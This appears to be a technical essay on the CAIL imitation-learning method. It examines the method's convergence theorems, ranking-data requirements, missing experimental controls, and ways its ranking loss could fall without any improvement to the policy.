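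$$T\cdot\frac{C_1C_2\sigma\sigma_1}{T^{3/2}} = \frac{C_1C_2\,\sigma\sigma_1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

A longer run therefore leaves less room for the weights to move. With all the constants equal to 1, the numbers are:

| Iterations $T$ | Theorem 2's bound on the squared gradient | Bound from $\mu$ alone | Most the weights can move in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |
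| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.001 |

The discriminator barely trains either. Each update moves it by at most $C_2\sigma/T$, so it moves at most $C_2\sigma$ in total, however long the run.

The weights did move in CAIL's experiments, since their averages ended up different for the five demonstrators. Those runs must have used learning rates outside the regime that the theorem describes, so the theorem does not explain their success.

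A useful theorem would bound the confidence gradient divided by $\mu$, which does not shrink just because the learning rate does. Dividing Theorem 2's bound by $\mu^2$ does not help, because the result grows as $T^{3/2}$. Holding $\mu$ fixed also fails, because the proof's error term $3\mu\sigma^2/\alpha$ then grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Raising $\alpha$ as $\mu$ falls is more promising. The outer loss becomes nearly flat in the weights when $\mu$ is small, so the smoothness condition would allow an $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\mu^2$. But the weights could then take very large steps, and the inner gradient grows with the weights, so the proof would also need a cap on the weights to keep $\sigma$ finite.

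The image-classification method Meta-Weight-Net has a convergence theorem with the same rate and the same problem. Shu and colleagues set the classifier's learning rate to $k/T$ and the weighting network's learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their formula for updating the weighting network contains the classifier's learning rate as a factor. They assume that the classifier's loss gradients are at most $\rho$ and the weighting function's gradient is at most $\delta$, so the gradient on the trusted images is at most $k\rho^2\delta/T$. Its square therefore falls at least as fast as $1/T^2$ regardless of what the network learns, and the network's total movement shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their experiments instead started the classifier's learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten after the 80th and 90th of 100 passes through the data.

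### A flat point may not be a good one

A proof that the weights reach a flat point would not show that the point is a good one. Zhang and colleagues note after Theorem 2 that the weights approach the minimum of the outer loss if that loss is convex in $\beta$. The loss is convex for a single pseudo-update of a linear discriminator, as in the five-demonstration example, because the new parameters depend linearly on the weights and the ranking loss is convex in the gaps. Convexity is not guaranteed for a discriminator with two hidden layers.

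In discussing Theorem 1, they leave out this condition and treat the minimum of the ranking loss as $\beta^*$, the weighting that gives the highest expected return. Their own definitions correctly distinguish the two, because the ranking loss depends only on how the reward orders ten recorded trajectories. Many weightings can put all 45 pairs in the right order, and CAIL's loss is zero for all of them, so the weights stop changing at whichever one they reach first. Two runs can therefore converge to different weights and produce policies of different quality.

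### Two players

Both theorems describe $\theta$ as minimizing a single inner loss, but AIRL trains a discriminator and a policy with opposed objectives, and steps that improve each one separately can move the pair away from a solution. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, the point $(x, y)$ spirals outward, and after 100 steps it is 64 percent farther from the solution than at the start.

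Theorem 2's proof would still hold with two players, because it uses only the maximum sizes of the gradients. For the same reason, it cannot show that the discriminator and the policy converge.

Theorem 1 is more informative here, because the alignment condition can fail as the policy comes to match the reweighted data. In the five-demonstration example, the two ranked demonstrations are tied again once the policy matches that data, and each discriminator step toward the tie narrows the gap that the weights had opened. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, these steps have negative alignment and the outer loss rises. CAIL's loss has zero gradient until the gap has almost closed, so the earlier narrowing doesn't show up in it.

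### What general theory offers

Most convergence proofs for bilevel problems assume that the inner problem is easy to solve. Of the ten earlier methods that Zeng and colleagues compare, some require strong convexity, meaning the inner loss curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Others require the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least proportional to how far the loss is above its minimum, so the gradient is zero only where the loss is at its minimum. The rest add a regularization term to a reinforcement learning problem.

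Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies neither of the first two conditions for the usual kinds of policy. Zeng and colleagues show that adding a bonus for randomness restores a form of the second condition when there are finitely many states and actions. AIRL's reward already includes such a bonus, $-\log\pi(a|s)$. A discriminator that is linear in fixed features, with a small penalty on the size of its parameters, would have a strongly convex loss for any fixed policy and nonnegative weights. CAIL's discriminator is a neural network, and its loss is not strongly convex.

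Without such conditions, the outer problem may not be well defined. If several inner solutions are equally good, the outer loss depends on which one the learner finds. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) describes two ways to resolve this: an optimistic formulation assumes the solution that is best for the outer loss, and a pessimistic one assumes the worst. In CAIL, two discriminators could fit the weighted demonstrations equally well but rank the ten trajectories differently, and CAIL uses whichever one gradient descent produces. A pessimistic version would optimize the weights so that even the worst of these discriminators ranks the trajectories well, but that adds a third level of optimization.

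CAIL's one-step shortcut makes it a single-loop method. *Linear Convergence Analysis of Single-loop Algorithm for Bilevel Optimization via Small-gain Theorem* (2024) explains that such methods are harder to analyze than nested ones because the outer gradient is only approximate. When the outer problem is not convex, the guarantees the paper surveys only cover convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best solution.

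Less is known about convergence when the inner problem is itself a game. *Overcoming Lower-Level Constraints in Bilevel Optimization* (2024) gives a single-loop algorithm for an inner minimax problem that is convex for one player and concave for the other, but leaves its convergence analysis to future work. GAIL fits that description if the program stores the discriminator's output and the policy's occupancy measure as tables instead of neural networks. Even with tables, AIRL fits less well because its policy maximizes $\log D - \log(1-D)$. This is not the exact opposite of the discriminator's objective, so the two players are not solving one minimax problem.

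*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for adversarial imitation, but only with a fixed set of demonstrations. It adds two penalties to the usual objective. One penalizes large squared rewards on both the expert's and the learner's data, and the other penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. With $N$ expert trajectories and $K$ practice episodes, the bound on the distance from the solution of this penalized game is proportional to $1/K + 1/N$, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling both numbers roughly halves it. The result does not carry over directly to the game without penalties. It also applies to a policy chosen at random from all $K$ produced in training, whereas CAIL reports the last one.

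In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Li, Zhou and Zhang prove a guarantee for a learner that also builds a model of the environment. The number of demonstrations the learner needs grows with the variance of the expert's return, which is a disadvantage when the data are of mixed quality. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the variance is largest when half of the trajectories have a return of 0 and half have a return of 1. The guarantee is also relative to the expert's average return, so for a mixture it ensures only that the learner performs about as well as the average demonstration.

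The closest result to what CAIL would need comes from inverse reinforcement learning. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, a different group from CAIL's, also solves a bilevel problem in a single loop. The outer problem adjusts a neural network reward to make the expert's actions as likely as possible, and the inner problem finds the best policy for that reward, with a bonus for randomness. For a run of $K$ iterations, the reward's learning rate is proportional to $1/K^{s}$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. The total distance the reward's parameters can travel therefore grows with $K$, while the corresponding distance for the weights in CAIL's Theorem 2 shrinks.

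They prove that the algorithm finds the best possible reward when the networks are extremely wide, because the problem is then almost concave in the reward's parameters. The guaranteed rate is very slow, since halving the target for the squared gradient multiplies the number of steps by 256. The near-concavity argument suits their outer objective, which is a likelihood, but not CAIL's ranking loss.

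None of these results covers weights that change the demonstrations while an adversarial learner is training on them. They do suggest precautions, such as penalizing large discriminator outputs, keeping an entropy bonus in the policy's reward, and changing the weights more slowly than the discriminator and the policy.

### Is joint training unstable?

*Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods such as CAIL, which learn confidence weights during imitation, create a bilevel problem that "can become unstable and hard to converge". Its alternative cleans the demonstrations before imitation starts, using a diffusion model trained on a few optimal demonstrations. The model adds noise to a flawed demonstration to blur its mistakes and then removes the noise.

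Their experiments do not test the claim on CAIL, which is not among the six methods they compare with their own. The best evidence for instability concerns BCND, a form of behavioral cloning that takes its weights from the policy it is training. Wang and colleagues report that BCND sometimes collapses when most of the demonstrations are flawed. On one dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, BCND's return was 192, compared with 815 for cloning without weights. A policy that sets its own weights can reinforce its own mistakes. CAIL's ranking set provides an outside check, so BCND's failures are weak evidence that CAIL is unstable.

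CAIL's published curves don't show whether the weights converge either. For the three simulated tasks, they plot the true return during training, and Zhang and colleagues describe the convergence as fast. For the real robot arm, the paper reports only the final return. It doesn't plot the outer loss, the confidence gradient or the weights over time. A steady return would look the same whether the weights had converged, were still drifting without affecting the policy, or had stopped changing at the first correct ranking.

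The variation between runs is mixed evidence about whether CAIL trains stably. The standard deviation of its return was only 1.2 on the real robot arm, where several other methods had standard deviations above 500. On Ant it was 940, about a quarter of the average return and more than three times 2IWIL's. CAIL also performed worse on Ant when either learning rate was outside its stable range. These results suggest that CAIL can train stably with tuned settings, but nobody has yet shown how often it fails to.

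AIRL itself may cause more trouble. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues left it out of their results table because it performed poorly on their simulated robots despite extensive tuning, and they note that two other groups had similar problems. Their test was harsher than CAIL's because they gave each method only one expert trajectory, but it would still be wise to get AIRL working without weights before adding the outer loss.

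### What to log

An implementation should log the outer loss before and after each real discriminator update, always on the full ranking set. CAIL's loss does not distinguish a clear ranking from a near-tie, so the log should also include the number of correctly ordered pairs and the smallest gap among them. If that gap keeps shrinking while the outer loss stays at zero, the reward is flattening. The Bradley-Terry loss, logged alongside CAIL's but not used for training, rises as this happens.

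Gradient alignment is the cosine between $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_{\tau+1})$ and the negative of the discriminator's actual Adam step. A positive cosine means that the imitation and ranking losses favor updates in broadly the same direction. Occasional negative values are normal with small batches, but a cosine that stays negative means that the weights have not brought the two losses into agreement or that the policy has caught up with them. Each measurement needs an extra gradient over the whole ranking set, but measuring once every 50 or 100 iterations is enough. When CAIL's outer gradient is exactly zero, the cosine is undefined, and the Bradley-Terry gradient can be used instead.

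The confidence gradient is only informative once it is divided by the learning rate $\mu$, because otherwise a decaying $\mu$ looks like convergence. If the inner loss is an average over a batch of $n$ pairs, the gradient should also be multiplied by $n$ so that runs with different batch sizes are comparable. An implementation that learns $b = \log\beta$ should record the derivative with respect to $\beta$, because the derivative with respect to $b$ contains an extra factor of $\beta$ and vanishes for any pair whose weight is close to zero.

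A small value can still have several causes. The ranking may be solved, in which case the outer gradient is also zero. The discriminator may be so confident about the demonstrations that their loss gradients have vanished. Or the outer gradient may be large but unrelated to anything the weights can change. Logging the size of the outer gradient and the average discriminator output on demonstrated pairs is enough to distinguish these cases.

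Another check is to freeze the weights near the end of a run and continue training the discriminator and the policy. If the outer loss and the true return hold steady, the weights suit a trained learner. If the outer loss rises, the weights were only compensating for a discriminator that was still changing.

A final check is to repeat the run with different random seeds and compare the weights as well as the returns. One simple way is to average each trajectory's weight within a run and correlate these averages between seeds. If the returns agree but the weights do not, the rankings have not determined the weights, so the weights should not be read as a measure of demonstration quality. CAIL's appendix gives the number of seeds as ten in its implementation details but five in the description of each task. Five is few for judging stability. If the returns are roughly normally distributed,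 the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one measured from five runs, so for the 940 measured on Ant, the true value could be anywhere from 560 to 2,700.

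## How much ranking data is needed

On Reacher, CAIL scored as well with one comparison between two trajectories as with a complete ranking of all 200. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that CAIL uses demonstrations efficiently. But we would see the same result if the rankings contributed little, and no published experiment tests which explanation is right.

### The label experiment

Zhang and colleagues gave each method 200 Reacher demonstrations and varied how many of them had a known rank. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL received evenly spaced confidence scores instead of ranks, from 1 for the best ranked trajectory down to 0 for the worst. The *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* gives the average returns and standard deviations:

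| Ranked trajectories | CAIL | 2IWIL | IC-GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | −8.0 ± 2.4 | −33.5 ± 4.9 | −56.4 ± 10.1 | −83.7 ± 18.6 |
| 4 (2%) | −8.7 ± 3.6 | −34.4 ± 3.2 | −53.7 ± 4.0 | −85.8 ± 15.3 |
| 10 (5%) | −7.3 ± 2.0 | −23.3 ± 4.1 | −61.0 ± 5.0 | −82.3 ± 10.2 |
| 20 (10%) | −8.1 ± 2.9 | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −54.1 ± 6.0 | −73.2 ± 21.6 |
| 40 (20%) | −7.1 ± 1.7 | −24.5 ± 3.0 | −58.8 ± 3.4 | −91.8 ± 15.4 |
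| 100 (50%) | −7.5 ± 2.3 | −30.0 ± 2.7 | −44.6 ± 8.3 | −38.6 ± 35.8 |
| 200 (100%) | −7.8 ± 3.0 | −25.2 ± 6.9 | −57.1 ± 3.7 | −27.2 ± 37.2 |

Unweighted AIRL scored −25.9 on the same task, and the optimal demonstrations scored −4.3. With a single comparison, CAIL closed 83 percent of the gap between these scores. CAIL's seven averages differ by at most 1.6 points, which is less than any of its standard deviations, and show no trend.

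The experiment could still have missed a useful effect. If each average comes from five runs, the 95 percent interval for the improvement from increasing the ranking data from 1 to 100 percent is about −3.8 to 4.2. CAIL was only about 3.5 points short of the optimal demonstrations, so extra rankings could in principle close that gap without the experiment clearly detecting it.

2IWIL and IC-GAIL don't improve steadily with more labels either. Zhang and colleagues explain that a ranking gives the order of the trajectories but not the distances between them, so evenly spaced scores are inaccurate however many there are. T-REX does improve, but only once half the trajectories are ranked, and its results then vary enormously between runs. It doesn't always need that many rankings, since Brown and colleagues originally trained it on 12 ranked trajectories per Atari game and as few as nine for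 the simulated robots. Its poor scores here may be due more to the task or the implementation than to the number of rankings.

### Counting the information

Ranking two trajectories gives 1 bit of information. Ranking ten gives 45 pairs but fewer than 45 bits, because many comparisons follow from others. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders, so the ranking contains at most $\log_2(10!) \approx 21.8$ bits. A complete ranking of all 200 trajectories contains at most 1,245 bits. Reacher has 10,000 state-action weights, so the complete ranking contains at most about one bit for every eight weights.

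If the demonstrations, the random seed and the choice of the two ranked trajectories are fixed, the annotator's answer can lead to only two possible training runs, and so to only two sets of 10,000 weights. Everything else about those weights must come from the demonstrations, the starting weights, and how the discriminator generalizes from ranked trajectories to similar unranked ones.

One bit of ranking information can be enough if the data have a simple structure. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies data from six demonstrators who mix one good and one bad policy at different rates. The program first learns to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. This separates the pairs into two groups but doesn't reveal which group is good. An expert then checks a few labels, and if most are wrong, the program swaps the groups. The main experiments used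 five checks, but one worked about as well. When the demonstrators' rates of good behavior ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the initial classification was more than 99.9 percent accurate on all four tasks.

The method depends on knowing who recorded each demonstration and on the demonstrators differing enough. When the demonstrators' rates were only 0.05 to 0.15, between 43 and 79 percent of the pairs initially labeled good were actually good. Reacher's demonstrations may have a similarly helpful structure. They come from five stages of one policy's training, and in the bad ones the arm spins without reaching the target. Comparing spinning with reaching could be enough to adjust the weights in the right direction.

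### One comparison, or something else?

The results may therefore be flat because one comparison is enough on this task, or because much of CAIL's gain doesn't come from the rankings. AIRL's score of −25.9 shows that some difference between the methods matters, but they differ in more than the rankings. CAIL also changes its weights throughout training and has an extra learning rate that the experimenters can tune.

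Changing the weights might help by itself. In image classification, Ren and colleagues tested random example weights as well as learned ones. Random weights did about as well as no weights on two of the tests. They suggested that random weights performed as they did on a third test, where wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, because they act as a strong regularizer, which keeps the network from fitting the noise. Ren and colleagues also varied the size of their trusted set and concluded that the set acts more like a regularizer than like extra training data.

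Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 2IWIL on AIRL, the same inner learner that CAIL uses. With two ranked trajectories, it also had the same single bit of ranking information as CAIL, with one trajectory scored 1 and the other 0. It scored −33.5, worse than AIRL without weights. This makes it unlikely that just any uneven weighting would produce CAIL's gain, but it doesn't show that the gain came from the comparison.

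Zhang and colleagues also don't specify how they chose the two trajectories, which matters for interpreting the result. Two trajectories drawn at random would come from the same policy, out of five, about 20 percent of the time, and only 36 percent of draws would include one from the optimal policy. CAIL's standard deviation was only 2.4. That small spread would be expected if every run used the same well-chosen pair, but if each run drew its own random pair, a method that relied on the ranking should have given very uneven results.

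### The missing controls

Three controls would go a long way toward settling the question, each with the same code, demonstrations and learning rates as the original runs:

- Frozen weights: set $\alpha = 0$, so that every weight stays at 1.
- Shuffled rankings: give the ranked trajectories a random order, fixed for the whole run.
- Reversed rankings: label the worst trajectory as the best, and so on down the list.

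The expected Reacher scores depend on where the gain comes from:

| Control | From the rankings | From changing the weights in any way | From another part of the implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | about −26 | about −26 | about −8 |
| Shuffled | around −26, varying with the shuffle | about −8 | about −8 |
| Reversed | below −26 | about −8 | about −8 |

Intermediate results would mean that several causes contribute. With two ranked trajectories, the reversed control is the most informative, because the reversed order is the only other ranking the annotator could have given. Shuffling two trajectories is of little use, since half of the shuffles reproduce the correct order. With ten trajectories, a random order gets 22.5 of the 45 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so several shuffles are necessary.

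The program should also log the outer loss and the spread of the weights. CAIL's loss barely penalizes ties, so a wrong ranking might flatten the reward and leave the weights near 1. In that case, a score near −26 would show that the wrong ranking had little effect, but it wouldn't show what the correct ranking does.

Another control randomly reassigns the final weights from a successful run to different state-action pairs, then trains AIRL with those weights fixed. This preserves the variation in the weights but breaks the link between each weight and the pair it was learned for. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a comparable control for methods that select robot demonstrations, comparing each selection with a random subset of the same size and with the full dataset. On one task, the success rate was 76.5 percent when training on the shortest half of the demonstrations, 70.7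 percent on a random half, and 79.7 percent on the full dataset. No selection method significantly outperformed the full dataset.

Xu and colleagues' results also show why all the controls need the same evaluation procedure. One selection method outperformed using the full data by 10 percentage points under the original procedure. With the same training seeds, it did 1 point worse than the full data after they changed which checkpoint they reported, the number of test runs and the evaluation seed.

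Five runs of each of the three main controls would take about 5.4 hours on one processor, at the published 1,291 seconds per Reacher run. Five runs should be enough to detect the gap between −8 and −26, because it is very large compared with the usual spread. No later paper appears to have run these controls on CAIL.

### What the theory of comparisons offers

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give an argument for why a few comparisons can go a long way. Their method, D-REX, creates its own rankings by adding increasing amounts of noise to an imitated policy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$, and let $\Phi_i$ be the discounted total of the features along trajectory $i$. If trajectory $j$ is better than $i$, then

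$$w^\top(\Phi_j - \Phi_i) > 0.$$

This inequality divides the space of possible $w$ in two and rules out one side. If each new comparison removes half of the remaining wrong candidates, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them is left after $k$ comparisons. Seven comparisons then remove 99 percent, and ten remove 99.9 percent.

The argument assumes random, independent comparisons, which Brown and colleagues concede are infeasible in practice. The comparisons in a ranking are not independent, since in a ranking of ten trajectories, the nine comparisons between neighbors imply the other 36. Removing most of the candidates can also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the region of remaining candidates shrinks evenly in ten dimensions, removing 99.9 percent of its volume only halves its width.

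Even with few features, additional ranked demonstrations can help a lot. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tests a method that infers a linear reward from ranked demonstrations, using small grid worlds with four features. The resulting policy's average shortfall was 1.796 with two ranked demonstrations, 0.393 with five, 0.026 with ten, and 0.006 with 20 or 30. The improvement is steep at first, then levels off. If one comparison is enough on Reacher, CAIL's results there have already leveled off at the smallest possible ranking set.

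The half-space argument applies to CAIL's weights when the discriminator is linear and takes a single pseudo-update on the whole dataset. The induced returns are then linear in the weights, so each comparison again rules out one side of a flat boundary. Ten ranked trajectories supply at most nine independent comparisons, so the 10,000 weights can change in at least 9,991 independent directions without affecting the ranking. With a neural network, the boundaries are curved and move as the discriminator trains.

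Real comparisons contain mistakes, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this model for a linear reward with $d$ known features. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the estimated reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

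where $C$ is a constant. Halving the error thus takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound measures error only in directions that the comparisons cover. For rankings of several items, $n$ counts whole rankings instead of pairs, and CAIL has only one ranking. CAIL's discriminator also learns its own features, so $d$ has no obvious value.

Even a good reward estimate may not produce a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward stays at least 0.1 below the optimum on average for every $n$ above 1. This happens because the estimate is too high for actions that the data rarely cover. A pessimistic estimate avoids the problem by discounting those actions. CAIL's imitation reward gives some of the same protection because it is low where the weighted demonstrations are sparse.

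More comparisons don't fix every error. Kim and colleagues construct datasets in which a Bradley-Terry reward estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount, even though some mixture of the demonstrators' behavior is arbitrarily close to optimal.

Research on bilevel reinforcement learning bounds a different quantity, the number of samples an algorithm needs before the gradient of the outer objective is nearly zero. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$, where $\epsilon$ is again the target for the squared gradient. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) improves this to $\epsilon^{-2}$, so halving the target multiplies the samples by 4 instead of 8. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First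 Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the same rate for a single-loop method with neural network policies. They also show that the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which the 2025 bound assumes, can fail even for smooth policies.

These bounds have little bearing on CAIL's ranking set. In the single-loop method, the outer variable is the reward, and every iteration collects and labels new trajectories from the current policy. CAIL uses one fixed ranking and changes the reward only indirectly, through the demonstrations. It could reach a point where the gradient of its ranking loss is zero and still rank all trajectories outside that set badly.

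A useful bound for CAIL would show how well weights that fit the ranking set order new trajectories. A standard counting argument gives a rough version. Suppose there are $N$ candidate weightings, and one of them correctly orders $m$ independent comparisons between trajectories outside the training data. With 95 percent confidence, it will get at most a share $(\ln N + 3)/m$ of new comparisons wrong. If each weight can only be on or off, guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percent takes:

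| One weight for each | Number of weights | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 5 | 65 |
| Trajectory | 200 | about 1,400 |
| State-action pair | 10,000 | about 69,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and the real requirement may be far lower because many weightings produce almost the same reward. They show how much the guarantee improves with fewer weights. If the demonstrators are known, a builder with only ten ranked trajectories should start with one weight per demonstrator.

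### Which trajectories to rank

The ranked trajectories should cover the full range of quality and include every demonstrator. With five equally represented demonstrators, a random sample of ten from 200 trajectories leaves out at least one demonstrator about 46 percent of the time. Taking two trajectories from each demonstrator avoids this. The bad trajectories should fail in different ways, because a ranking that contains only collisions gives no direct evidence about dropped bottles.

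Features that don't affect quality should not correlate with the ranking. If every good trajectory also starts close to the target, the discriminator may reward the starting position. Length often causes this problem. Xu and colleagues found that a published quality score, based on the frequencies in the robot's motion, sorted one task's demonstrations almost exactly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.999. Including a long good trajectory and a short bad one helps separate length from quality.

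With merge sort, the annotator can rank ten trajectories in at most 25 comparisons instead of judging all 45 pairs. The order of the remaining pairs follows from those answers, so one wrong answer can misplace several trajectories. Comparisons that were hard to judge are therefore worth repeating.

### How much labeling mistakes cost

On the simulated one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated errors in 15 percent of pairs, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine ranked trajectories produce. The CAIL paper reports no such test, and with only two ranked trajectories, a single mistake reverses CAIL's entire training signal. If the rankings were as accurate as those of T-REX's crowd workers, this would happen in 12 to 37 percent of cases.

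Noise also increases the number of labels required. If mistakes are independent, a label that is right 88 percent of the time carries 0.47 bits, so about two of them match one reliable comparison. At 63 percent accuracy, a label carries only 0.05 bits, and it takes about 20. Asking more people may not help, because the crowd workers' accuracy already came from six votes per pair. It is better to start with trajectories that clearly differ in quality and add closely matched ones later.

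The order in which demonstrations were produced during training can sometimes replace human labels. Brown and colleagues also ranked T-REX's robot demonstrations by when another policy had produced them during its training, assuming that later attempts were better. On most tests, the results were comparable to those with the true ranking. This could also work for recordings of a person learning a task, provided that the person improved.

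### How many to hold back

Three ranked trajectories are too few for a held-out check on the learned reward, since a random reward ranks them correctly one time in six. With four, a random reward gets a perfect score 4 percent of the time. With five, the check can allow up to one wrong pair out of ten, and a random reward will still pass only 4 percent of the time. With six, it can allow up to two wrong pairs out of 15, and a random reward will pass about 3 percent of the time.

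A reasonable starting point is therefore 16 ranked trajectories, ten for training and six for testing. Sorting the two groups separately takes at most 36 comparisons. Six test trajectories can be enough to show that the reward orders new behavior better than chance, but they are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. Testing on 30 separate pairs would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the true accuracy is 90 percent. Anyone who repeatedly uses the test set to choose settings will need a new one for the final test.

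Before collecting a larger ranking, a builder can check whether it would help by training with two, five and ten ranked trajectories, then repeating the ten-trajectory run with the order reversed. If the true return improves as more trajectories are ranked, collecting more rankings is sensible. If the reversed ranking works just as well as the correct one, more rankings are unlikely to help until the builder finds out why.

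## Passing the ranking test without a better policy

In CAIL, the outer loss changes only the confidence weights, so the discriminator and the policy are not trained to rank trajectories correctly. Gaming the outer loss means lowering it without improving the policy's true return, and this can therefore happen in two ways. The weights may satisfy the rankings without favoring better demonstrations, or the reward may order every recorded trajectory correctly while the policy finds new behavior that earns a high reward but a poor true return.

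There is little direct evidence about gaming in CAIL. Zhang and colleagues report no test for it. The *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* lists five test trajectories for each task but gives no ranking accuracy for them. Most of the evidence comes from methods that learn or optimize rewards differently, so it shows what can go wrong but doesn't establish that any of it happened in CAIL.

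### Memorizing the ranked trajectories

In Reacher, the ten ranked trajectories contain 500 of the 10,000 demonstrated state-action pairs. Suppose that two of these trajectories are in the wrong order by 10 points of undiscounted induced return. A weight $\beta$ adds $\log\beta$ to the reward of its pair, provided that the discriminator can fit each pair separately. Giving every step of the better trajectory a weight of 1.11 and every step of the worse one a weight of 0.90 then shifts the gap by

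$$50\times(\log 1.11 - \log 0.90) = 10.5,$$

which is enough to correct the order. The other 198 trajectories keep a weight of 1. The policy therefore learns from almost the same data as before, and its true return hardly changes.

How far CAIL can improve its ranking without improving the policy depends on the discriminator. If the discriminator treats similar pairs alike, changing the weights of ranked trajectories also changes the weights of similar unranked ones. A more flexible discriminator can treat the 500 ranked pairs as special cases. CAIL's has more than 10,000 parameters, which is probably enough to do this. A simple check is to compare how much $\log\beta$ varies among the ranked trajectories and among the 190 others. If nearly all the variation is among the ranked ones, the optimizer is mostly memorizing.

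Small changes of this kind cannot explain CAIL's result on Reacher. Training on nearly unweighted data should give about the same return as AIRL, which scored −25.9, but CAIL scored about −8. Much larger weights on the best ranked trajectories could have raised the score, but that would not be gaming the test, because the policy would have been imitating better data.

### Flattening the reward

CAIL's outer loss treats a tie as almost perfect, so the optimizer can also reduce the loss by removing differences in reward between trajectories. One way is to give more weight to demonstrations that the policy already matches, where the induced reward is zero. The demonstrations for Reacher and Ant include some that are worse than random. An untrained policy is probably closer to these than to the optimal ones, so raising their weights would make the discriminator's task harder and flatten the reward,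 leaving little signal to update the policy.

This route is harder to complete than it looks because exact ties are unlikely. Suppose the worst of five demonstrators has a weight of 5 and the others have 0. Once the policy copies that demonstrator, the discriminator gets no training signal on most of what the other four did, so its reward on their ranked trajectories depends on how the network extrapolates. The confidence gradient also holds the policy fixed, so it cannot move the policy toward a future tie. Near-ties are more likely when ranked comparisons conflict, since CAIL's loss then favors smaller reward gaps.

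A policy that successfully imitates good demonstrations also flattens an unstructured discriminator, so a flat reward late in training does not prove gaming. To tell the two cases apart, a builder has to check which demonstrations have the high weights or what the policy does.

### Ranking by length

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the induced return of a $T$-step trajectory by

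$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.1$, a 1,000-step trajectory gains 10.0 and a 200-step trajectory gains 8.7. Without discounting, the gains are 100 and 20. If the other rewards are small, a positive constant ranks trajectories from longest to shortest, whatever happened in them, and a negative constant ranks them from shortest to longest.

This does not affect Reacher, because every trajectory has 50 steps and gains the same 3.95. In Ant, a fall ends the episode, so length is partly a legitimate sign of quality. But length does not distinguish an ant that runs forward from one that wanders slowly without falling. Zhang and colleagues may have avoided the problem by accident in their published Ant experiment. They collected 200 trajectories of at most 1,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps. If these counts are exact, every trajectory ran to the limit,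 so length could not affect the ranking.

The robot arm's trajectories average 1,000 steps, half the limit, so their lengths probably vary. But no constant reward per step ranks them all correctly, because a good delivery and a collision both end the episode early. If a collision ends the episode soonest, the shortest path takes longer and a detour takes longest, then a positive reward ranks two of the three pairs correctly and a negative reward ranks one.

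Normalizing the weights stops the optimizer from adding a constant to the reward everywhere, but not from adding one only on the ranked trajectories. Raising all the weights on these trajectories to 1.105 adds 0.1 to the reward at each of their steps. If they make up 5 percent of the data, the other weights only have to fall to 0.994 to keep the mean at 1.

AIRL can also create such a constant without any contribution from the weights. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes demonstrations, including the ranked ones. If it outputs 0.9 on all of them, the reward is 2.2 at every step, and the discounted return of a 1,000-step demonstration is 29 points higher than that of a 200-step one. If the longer trajectories in the ranking set are also the better ones, the outer loss can be close to zero before the method has learned any useful weights.

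The discriminator also gives negative rewards to most of what the untrained policy does. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that agents trained with AIRL therefore often end an episode early to avoid further penalties. So the same discriminator can score long demonstrations higher in the ranking test and still push the policy to fall early.

GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, has the opposite bias because it is never negative. In one of Kostrikov and colleagues' examples, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the current policy goes from state 2 back to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, so GAIL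 favors the detour. Under AIRL's formula, the move back gets an extremely negative reward, so the detour scores lower than the direct route.

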